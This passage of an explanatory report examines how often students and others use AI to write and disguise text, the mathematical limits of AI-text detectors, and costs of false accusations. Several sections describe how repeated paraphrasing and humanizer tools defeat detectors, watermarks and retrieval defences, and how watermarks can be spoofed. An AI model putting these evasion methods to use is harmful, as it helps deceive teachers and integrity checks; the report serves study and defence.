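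## How common the practice is

Published figures often mix up how many people use AI to write, how many reword a text to hide where it came from, and how many of those succeed. In a class of 100 students, 60 might ask a chatbot for help with an essay, 12 might have a model reword something to get past a check, and 9 of those 12 might succeed. Most published figures count people like the 60. Barracuda's estimate that models wrote half of all spam, for instance, doesn't measure how many spammers were trying to disguise a text.

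Researchers can estimate the first number with detectors or surveys, and the second by asking people, who may lie. Nobody can count the third directly, because a successfully disguised text looks like honest work to whoever checks it. Students can't supply the number either, since a student whose essay passed doesn't know whether the rewording evaded the detector or the teacher never ran it. Experiments such as the Notre Dame test measure how often a humanizer evades a detector, but only on texts whose origin the researchers already know.

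### Correcting for an imperfect test

A detector flags some machine-written essays and a few honest ones. If *s* is the true share of machine-written essays, the share it flags is *s* × TPR + (1 − *s*) × FPR. Solving for *s* gives

> true share = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a detector flags 20% of a university's essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If it catches 90% of machine-written essays, their true share is 0.19 / 0.89, or 21%. If disguise has cut the catch rate to 60%, their true share is 0.19 / 0.59, or 32%. The university can't tell these cases apart from the flag rate alone, because it is 20% in both.

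If a detector catches 90% of undisguised machine essays and 4% of humanized ones, its catch rate for all machine essays would fall from 90% to 60% if only about 35% of the students who used a model also used a humanizer. Those students' essays would make up 11% of the total.

The formula also implies that a detector flagging 20% of essays must catch at least 20% of those written by machine, because at that rate the true share of machine-written essays would already be 100%. False alarms matter more when flags are rare. If a detector flags 3% of essays and its FPR is also 3%, there may be no machine-written essays.

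### Turnitin's figures

The largest counts come from Turnitin, which sells the detector that produces them. Its *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) gives the share of university submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 that scored above 80% for AI writing. The last two columns apply the formula with an assumed false positive rate (FPR) of 1%.

| Country | Submissions | Scored above 80% | True share if the detector catches 90% | If it catches 60% |
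|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33 million | 19.4% | 21% | 31% |
| United Kingdom | 2.1 million | 9.8% | 10% | 15% |
| Australia | 3.1 million | 10.2% | 10% | 16% |

In secondary schools the share was 5% to 6% in all three countries.

Many more students let a model write part of an essay. *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that about half of the American university work contained at least some AI writing. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) puts the Australian share at 53.6%. Australian students therefore seem to use models about as often as Americans, but only half as often to write nearly the whole essay.

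These figures are shares of submissions, not of students. They are not rates of cheating, because some teachers allow AI and a student who has a model polish her own draft may also get a high score. The figures also leave out all text that was disguised well enough to escape detection.

The trend is harder to estimate than the level. Turnitin (2026) reported in February that about 15% of essays since October 2025 had scored above 80%, up from 3% when it launched its first detector in April 2023. But Turnitin added a feature for recognizing humanized text in 2025, according to THE Journal's *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025), so the newer version may catch essays that the older one missed. If the old version caught half of the machine-written essays and the new one catches 90%, both with a false positive rate of 1%, the true share rose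 from about 4% to 16%, roughly fourfold instead of fivefold. A better detector probably explains some of the rise but not most of it.

Turnitin has an interest in high figures, because they suggest that universities need a detector. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* that Newcastle and Westminster have decided not to renew their contracts, following Southampton. Turnitin now promotes Clarity, a writing program that lets teachers see how students use AI. Turnitin's *Data shows a nearly 50% drop in near-total outsourcing of student writing* (2026) credits Clarity with the drop. Students who know a teacher can watch them write have a reason to write more themselves. But teachers who choose such a program may also set different assignments, which may explain part of the drop.

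Quetext, another company that sells checking software, flagged a much higher share, 84.64%, of the documents its users checked in 2026 as AI-assisted. People tend to upload a text to a checker when they already have doubts about it, so that figure is a poor guide to writing in general.

### What students admit

In a December 2025 poll of 1,054 British undergraduates, 95% said they used AI for something (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*). Kortext, a company whose study software uses AI, sponsored the poll. For assessed work, the most common use was having a chatbot explain a concept (61%).

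Far fewer students had handed in a model's text. The share who had put it directly into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in the latest year. The share who had edited generated text before including it rose from 13% to 25% between 2024 and 2025, then stayed the same. The share who had edited it with a digital tool rose from 5% to 18%, then fell to 17%. Only direct use, which involves no disguise, grew in the latest year.

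Survey results depend heavily on the question asked. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 students at seven British universities, in which 32% said they did not use AI for their studies at all. Stephenson and Armstrong's 95% includes AI use for any purpose, even hobbies. Among the AI users in the larger survey, 67% said they would not use it on an assignment if told not to, and 5.2% said they most of the time or always used it when told not to.

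Few surveys measure how often people use paraphrasing to hide where a text came from. Yang (2026), in *Generative AI-related academic misconduct among medical students*, surveyed students at one university in eastern China about the previous academic year. Of the 359 students whose answers passed the quality checks, 40 (11.1%) said they had used AI paraphrasing or translation to evade detection. The uncertainty range of 8.3% to 14.8% accounts only for chance. Yang has no record of how many invited students did not respond.

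In the same survey, 51 students had submitted AI-generated work without the required disclosure. Since 64 students had done at least one of the two things, 27 must have done both. The other 13 who reworded text to evade detection had not submitted undisclosed AI work. They may have been disguising a copied source, or their own writing for fear a detector would flag it.

Copyleaks' *2025 AI in Education Trends Report* (2025) gives a far higher figure, with 62% of about 1,100 American students saying they had modified AI output to avoid detection. Copyleaks sells a detector. Its question was also much broader, since it had no one-year limit and changing three words by hand would count as modifying. One in ten seems a better guess than six in ten for the share of students who use software to disguise a text in a given year, although the lower figure comes from a single university.

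People may also hide the truth from researchers. Kapoor, of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed Igor Chirikov, whose team surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 American research universities in spring 2024. The team used an indirect method that makes it easier to answer honestly about cheating. It estimated that at least 9% of the students who used AI had cheated with it. The share was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov calls the estimate conservative because students can't report a forbidden use unless they know it is forbidden. The data are also more than two years old.

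### Rewording for other reasons

Many students who use a paraphraser don't think they are hiding anything. Qutieshat, Annamma and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model use in dental education*, asked 454 final-year dental students in five countries what they did to avoid plagiarism or protect the integrity of their work when they used a language model. Of these students, 43.1% said they used paraphrasing or humanizing tools, and only 9.2% said they disclosed the model's help. The students who used these tools seem to see them as a way of following the rules, like citing a source. They are mistaken, and their teachers may still be misled, but counting everyone who uses a humanizer would overstate how many people intend to deceive.

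Some students also hide AI use out of fear. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) treats concealment as self-protection by students who expect teachers or classmates to think less of them, or who can't tell what the policy allows. In a YouGov poll of 2,373 students, three quarters of those who used AI reported stress about detectors wrongly flagging their work, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026). Studiosity, which sells support services for students, paid for the poll.

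The most common innocent reason is probably help with language. In the same poll, 87% of international students used AI, compared with 69% of domestic students. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 37% of undergraduates had used AI to improve their writing and 31% for translation or language support. Both shares are about three times the 11% in Yang's survey, though the students are in different countries. A teacher who learns only that a model reworded an essay should first consider that the student wanted better English.

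### The humanizer market

One humanizer company advertised more than 22 million users as of March 2026, according to Karr and colleagues. The company benefits from looking popular, and its total may include people who only wanted to check a text with the detector it also advertises. Sales can't be calculated from the user count alone. At $10 a month, the company would take in $4.4 million a month if one user in 50 paid, but $220,000 if one in 1,000 did.

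More is known about the advertising. A *New York Times* investigation in June 2026, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), found that videos showing students how to use humanizers and software that fakes typing were pervasive on TikTok and YouTube. The videos targeted school pupils as well as university students, and only some were labelled as advertising.

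Some companies sell tools both to people who check for AI writing and to people who use it. Grammarly offers professors a tool that examines a document's version history, and offers students one that humanizes text. GPTZero makes a detector, but its software can also write a complete paper, as Constantin (2026) notes in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*. A marketer posed as a teaching assistant on TikTok to promote GPTZero.

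Jenny Maxwell, head of education at Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, estimated that cheating makes up about 10% of students' AI use. Her company would look worse if the figure were higher, and the share of students who cheat may be different. The advertising shows that companies expect customers, but not how many they get.

### Research papers

Scientists also use models mostly to edit. In a survey by the publisher Wiley in early 2025, 38% of respondents used AI tools for proofreading. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) finds that over 10% of papers contain words typical of language models. The Notre Dame test gave roughly similar results, with two detectors flagging 9% and 15% of recent abstracts.

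Few authors disclose using language models. In a small sample of those who did, around 80% reported using them for editing or proofreading, and only 3.5% for generating text. Authors may be less willing to admit to generating text than to editing, so the true gap is probably smaller.

The 10% figure may be too low for AI use, because the count misses authors who remove the words typical of AI text. It also doesn't measure how often people disguise where a text came from. The count of 411 redundant health papers doesn't measure this either, because Maupin and colleagues counted repeated topics.

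### Cheating before and after ChatGPT

Cheating was common long before chatbots. Stanford researchers who survey American high schools found for years that 60% to 70% of students admitted to cheating, and their 2023 surveys found the same, according to Education Week (2024). Packback's *Generation AI* (January 2026), a survey of nearly 700 American college students, also found dishonesty in line with historical rates. Packback sells teaching software to colleges, which may prefer its products to a detector if they believe students are mostly honest.

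Word-for-word copying hasn't increased either. Turnitin's *"Responsible" Use of AI in Education is a Range* reports that 6.16% of submissions since April 2023 matched existing texts over more than 80% of their length, down from 6.86% in the three years before ChatGPT. Most of these submissions matched other students' papers. But text matching misses reworded copies, so the small fall could mean that fewer students copy or that some now reword what they copy.

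The stable rates are only partly reassuring, because a student who copied one worksheet in 2019 and a student who had a model write and disguise every essay in 2026 both count once as having cheated. The Stanford figures also date from a time when far fewer students used chatbots. The share of American students from middle school to college who use AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, according to RAND survey data in eSchool News (2026).

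Cheating accusations followed a different trend from the survey results. The Markup (2025) found through public-records requests that case counts at many California colleges rose during remote teaching, fell when students returned to classrooms and rose again after ChatGPT's release. The latest rise may reflect more cheating or more checking, since the colleges were buying AI detectors in the same period.

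Students think AI cheating is more common than their own admissions suggest. In a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers, one in ten said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, but six in ten thought students at their school regularly used AI to cheat, according to Education Week (2026). Some of that gap probably reflects reluctance to admit cheating. In Yang's survey, students who thought their peers were submitting undisclosed AI work were more likely to report AI misconduct themselves. They may have been following what they took to be the norm, or students who cheat may assume that everyone else does too.

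Yang's survey also provides some evidence on whether AI has led more students to cheat. It found 52 students who had cheated in older ways, such as sharing answers or copying an assignment, and 64 who had submitted undisclosed AI work or used AI to evade detection. Of these, 37 were in both groups, which leaves 27 students, or 7.5% of the sample, who reported only the AI-related behaviour. AI raised the share of students who cheat from 14.5% to 22% if none of those 27 would have cheated without it, but did not raise it at all if they would all have copied from a friend instead.

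## Whether cheap rewording makes provenance impossible to establish

Anyone can now change nearly every word of a text for a few cents, so it may seem that nobody can prove where a text came from any more. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Rewording can remove the evidence in a text's wording.
2. Rewording costs almost nothing.
3. Proof of provenance depends on the wording.
4. Therefore nobody can establish where a text came from.

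The claim about price is less doubtful than the other two. A leading model rewords 1,000 words for about six cents, and the only large expense left is checking for errors, which a cheat may skip.

### How well any detector could do

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, had a model reword machine-written news passages of about 300 tokens up to five times. A watermark test that had caught 99.3% of the passages at a 1% false positive rate caught only 9.7% afterward. The 9.7% figure appears to assume an attacker who could see the detector's scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to theirs. But even without those scores, two rounds of rewording brought the detection rate below 50%. Human raters judged that about 70% of the reworded passages preserved the content well.

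Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every possible detector. It depends on the total variation distance, or TV, which measures how far apart human and machine writing are. TV is the share of machine texts that the best possible detector would flag as machine-written, minus the share of human texts it would wrongly flag. If it flagged 90% of machine texts and 70% of human texts, TV would be 0.2. TV is 0 if people and models write identically and 1 if their texts never overlap.

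A detector's cut-off also sorts texts into two piles, so its true positive rate (TPR) can never exceed its FPR by more than TV:

> TPR ≤ FPR + TV

In the best case, the TPR already equals TV when the FPR is 0, then rises in step with the FPR until it reaches 1. The area under that line is the highest possible AUROC:

> AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
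|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.98 | 81% |

If the total variation distance between human and machine text were 0.2, no detector could be much use on a single text. Even at a distance of 0.8, where the AUROC could look excellent, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts would miss at least 19 of every 100 machine texts.

The theorem does not determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that it shrinks as models improve, and supported this with two small experiments. One used simple networks trained on artificial sequences of three tokens. The other compared four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, after reducing its vocabulary to five groups of tokens. In both, larger models came closer to the text they imitated. Companies have since trained chatbots to give helpful, polished answers rather than to write like an average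 person.

The same inequality lets us estimate TV from a detector's results. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-made texts and flagged about 0.01% of human ones. If those rates hold generally, the TV for such texts is at least about 0.97. The ordinary prose of language models is still easy to tell from human writing, even though models have improved greatly since GPT-2.

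Deliberately disguising machine-written text may make it statistically closer to human writing. In the Notre Dame test, Pangram's detection rate fell to 3% after a humanizer had changed the text. That doesn't show that the total variation distance between the humanized text and human writing was small, because a better detector might have found differences that Pangram missed. Rewording can therefore defeat particular detectors, but nobody has measured how much evidence a good disguise leaves for the best possible detector.

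### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit applies to one sample at a time. An investigator who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. They showed that the TV between collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², so if TV halves, the investigator needs about four times as many.

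If a detector flags 60% of posts by bots and 40% of posts by people, one flag is weak evidence. But if an investigator has 100 independent posts from each account, and treats an account as a bot when more than 50 are flagged, she will catch about 97% of the bots and wrongly accuse about 2% of the people. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, also calls the impossibility conclusion pessimistic, because it doesn't account for the number and length of the texts available.

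This reply helps a platform more than a teacher, who may have one essay of 1,500 words. A longer essay gives a detector more evidence, but the words in it depend on each other, so they add less than separate samples would. A university could pool the twenty essays that a student writes during her degree. But if her plain style resembles a model's in all of them, pooling would only make the wrong verdict look more certain. The proof doesn't rule out this error, because it compares models with people in general and not with one student.

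The reply also holds only if some difference between human and machine writing remains. At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.01, an investigator would need about 400 times as many samples as at 0.2, and few people write that much.

### Searching a provider's stored outputs

Much of the evidence of a text's provenance doesn't depend on its wording. Account records can link coordinated posts, and the events described in an unsigned letter can identify its writer even after a faithful paraphrase. For machine-written text, the nearest equivalent is the provider's record of what its model wrote.

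*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna and colleagues, 2023) proposes searching a record of a model's past outputs for text with a similar meaning. When Sadasivan and colleagues tested this defence, it worked well after one rewording. After five rewordings, when the attacker chose the version that was hardest to detect, its accuracy fell from 100% to below 60%. They were also able to cause false alarms.

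A match in a chatbot provider's records doesn't prove that the model composed the text. A student who asks a chatbot to proofread her own essay leaves an almost identical copy there. If a hundred students answer the same question with a chatbot's help, an essay written without one may also be close in meaning to one of the stored answers.

The absence of a match also doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. Each provider can search only its own records, which don't include what a student generates with a model on her own computer. Anthropic normally keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days, so a search in December would find nothing that a student had generated in September. Keeping the data longer would mean storing everyone's conversations, many of them private, to catch a small number of cheats. Sadasivan and colleagues raise the same privacy concern, and European law gives people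 a right to have their personal data erased.

### Drafts and typing records

Teachers can also use evidence of how a student wrote the essay. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, argues that universities should assess how students develop and defend their work. Goldbach, who built plagiarism-detection tools for a decade, points out that a hearing panel could check a copied sentence against its source and publication date, whereas an AI-text detector gives the panel only a number.

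Draft records are more useful for showing that a student wrote a text than for showing that the student cheated. An honest writer's record usually contains false starts and moved paragraphs, and may include a quotation added the day after the writer found the source. A large block of text that appears at once is weaker evidence of cheating, since the student may have pasted it from a draft written in another program.

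Software that imitates typing has made records of how a document was written easier to fake, and anyone can retype a chatbot's essay by hand. Faking two weeks of plausible revision takes more thought than faking a typing rhythm, so a long, messy revision history is still fairly good evidence of honest work.

This kind of checking burdens honest students. Tulane University's *Why AI Detection Cannot Be the Foundation of Academic Integrity* describes students saving version histories, screen recordings and keystroke logs in case they have to prove they wrote their own work. The teaching centre at the University of Kentucky warns that extra documentation can distract students from the point of an assignment.

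### Asking the writer

Tulane recommends a short conversation with the student about the submitted paper, with questions such as why she chose one source over another. A student who had a model reword an article she didn't understand would probably struggle to answer. One who had carefully studied a ghostwritten essay might do well, because the conversation tests whether she understands the paper, not who wrote it. In many courses, the university wants to assess understanding anyway. But a nervous student, or one who speaks English less well than she writes it, may struggle to explain her own work.

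The method also takes time. At 15 minutes each, conversations with 80 undergraduates take 20 hours for a single assignment.

Kentucky's teaching centre says that only direct observation can verify whether a student used AI during an assessment. In November 2026 the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, and Advance HE, which supports university teaching, published research based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions. Goldbach reports that they found many unsupervised assessments "can be completed to a high standard using AI tools". This finding reflects the opinions of people who set or take the assessments and doesn't measure how often students use AI to complete them. A supervised exam largely removes the problem, but it can't replace a dissertation that takes three months to research.

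### What European law requires

Providers can also mark their models' text, as Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission, the marks must be machine-readable and the output detectable as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the law and show the national authorities that its own measures are adequate.

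By November 18, 2026, 266 organizations had signed, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Systems already on the market in August got extra time. BriefTea's news item *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives December 2, 2026 as the start of the duty, but that is probably when the extra time ends. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, including several released before August.

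A watermark is part of the wording, so rewording can remove it. Very short texts might not carry one. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the people drafting the code set a length threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, after discussing it with major providers. Most restaurant reviews and social media posts are shorter than that.

Watermarks also leave most questions about provenance unanswered. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, so it can't show who wrote an anonymous threat or which accounts belong to one spammer. Schools and universities can apply to use the detector. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an attacker could learn enough about one kind of watermark to write text that falsely tested positive for it.

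Anthropic also attaches a signed note, called a Content Credential, to some files that Claude creates. The note is separate from the text, so rewording the text within the file doesn't necessarily affect it. But a student who pastes the text into her own document doesn't copy the note.

Under a separate rule in the law, organizations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Signatories that publish such text also commit to keeping suitable review policies, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A newspaper can therefore print a story reworded by a model without a label if a person checks it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A website with invented journalists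 couldn't honestly claim this exception, though it might be hard to prove that nobody had reviewed its articles. The rule doesn't cover an essay that a student hands in to a teacher.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 are machine-written and disguised. If a detector catches 30% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the 900 honest essays, it flags 39 essays, 30 of them (77%) correctly. Many universities decide misconduct cases on whether an offence is more likely than not. A flag alone would meet that standard here, and the university would punish nine innocent students if it relied on flags alone.

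Now suppose one honest student in five has a model polish her essay, as the rules allow. If the detector flags just under half of the polished essays, as GPTZero did with recent abstracts in the Notre Dame study, the false positive rate for honest essays rises to about 10%. The detector then flags 30 essays correctly and 90 wrongly, so only 25% of its flags are right.

Changing a detector's cut-off may not help. In an August 2026 study, Karr and colleagues used Pangram to score recent abstracts and lightly rewritten versions of them, with cut-offs from 0.4 to 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale. At every cut-off, Pangram flagged about 15% of the originals and 80% to 85% of the rewritten versions. The researchers describe a catch-22 in which a university can ban all AI editing, which denies legitimate help to multilingual and inexperienced writers, or rely on a detector that penalizes permitted editing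 and misses deliberate evasion. The study didn't examine actual punishments.

Other evidence can reduce false accusations. Suppose drafts clear 80% of the honest students among the 120 and wrongly clear 10% of the cheats. That leaves 18 honest students and 27 cheats. If a conversation then clears 90% of those honest students and 30% of those cheats, about 2 honest students and 19 cheats remain, so about 90% of the final accusations are right. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, though a shy student who drafts on paper could fail both. The extra checks also let more cheats go, and 81 of the 100 would escape punishment.

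Even a low false positive rate produces many false flags in a large institution. Tulane cites an example from Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, in which a 1% rate applied to 480,000 assessments a year gives 4,800 false flags. That count is slightly too high, because only honest work can be falsely flagged. If a tenth of the assessments were machine-written, there would be 4,320.

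A false accusation can seriously harm a student. Kentucky's teaching centre points to a growing number of students and families who say that schools or universities wrongly accused them. Accused students may have to prove their innocence through an unfamiliar process. Goldbach adds that a university that relies only on a detector's score can lose in court.

### Second-language writers

Detectors may also wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. Goldbach notes that in a 2023 study, seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by people who spoke English as a second language. Tulane explains that many detectors treat simple, predictable prose as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language often use simpler sentences. Those seven detectors are now old, so 61% is a poor estimate of the false alarm rate for current products.

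*Style as a Confound* (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing to test whether style alone changes a detector's result. The authors and content stayed the same, but some detectors gave the edited versions higher AI scores and others gave lower ones. Heavier editing went with larger changes in score. For 7 of the 13 detectors, the change was large enough to matter in practice by the usual statistical standards. A researcher who pays for help with her English may therefore look more or less suspicious depending on which detector a journal uses.

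A low average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 honest students write in a second language, and a detector wrongly flags 5.5% of them but only 0.5% of the other 900. It flags about ten students in total, so the company selling it can truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 1%, although the second-language writers are 11 times as likely as the others to be wrongly flagged.

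### Universities that drop detectors

Chopra (2026), in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*, reports that American universities are turning away from AI detectors even as chatbots make cheating easier. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) collects several universities' statements. Yale has disabled Turnitin's AI detector, as Vanderbilt did in 2023 after estimating that the tool could have mislabeled about 750 of its 75,000 papers from the previous year. Cornell thinks it "unlikely that detection technologies will provide a workable solution".

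Washington State University cancelled its contract in February 2026. Its detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and the university estimated that almost 1,500 of them were probably false alarms. Like Vanderbilt, it based this estimate on an assumed false positive rate of 1%. Its hearing results are more direct evidence. In the AI cases they heard from 2023 to 2025, its boards found one student in three "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. The university had therefore brought cases it couldn't prove, though some of those students may have used AI.

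Universities can leave Turnitin without rejecting AI detection. *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that University College London is phasing out Turnitin's submission and marking tool because of a proposed licence change and the possibility that students' work could help train AI.

The best argument for keeping a detector is that many students don't disguise anything. Suppose that, besides the 100 disguised essays, another 100 of the 1,000 come straight from a chatbot, and the detector catches 90% of those. With a false positive rate of 1% on the 800 honest essays, it flags 30 disguised essays, 90 undisguised ones and 8 honest ones, so 94% of its flags are right. If polishing raises the false positive rate to 10%, it flags 80 honest essays and 60% of its flags are right. Either way, it catches 120 of the 200 machine-written essays,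 which a teacher would find hard to match by reading.

Teachers still suspect students when detection software is turned off. They rely on their own impressions instead, and readers in the plagiarism experiment did little better than guessing on GPT-3's paraphrases. A good detector applied to every essay may be fairer than a teacher who checks only the students she already distrusts.

The argument against detectors is that people may trust a score even when they know it is unreliable, which Kentucky's teaching centre calls automation bias. The centre doesn't recommend detectors for assessing students, though it acknowledges that some teachers use them carefully and tell their students. Tulane accepts a score as a reason to look more closely, but not as a finding of misconduct. Karr and colleagues recommend the same, and would punish a student only if a person has also looked at the drafts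 and judged that the student didn't do enough of the work. Checking each flag this way takes staff time, and a university that can't spare it may be better off without the detector.
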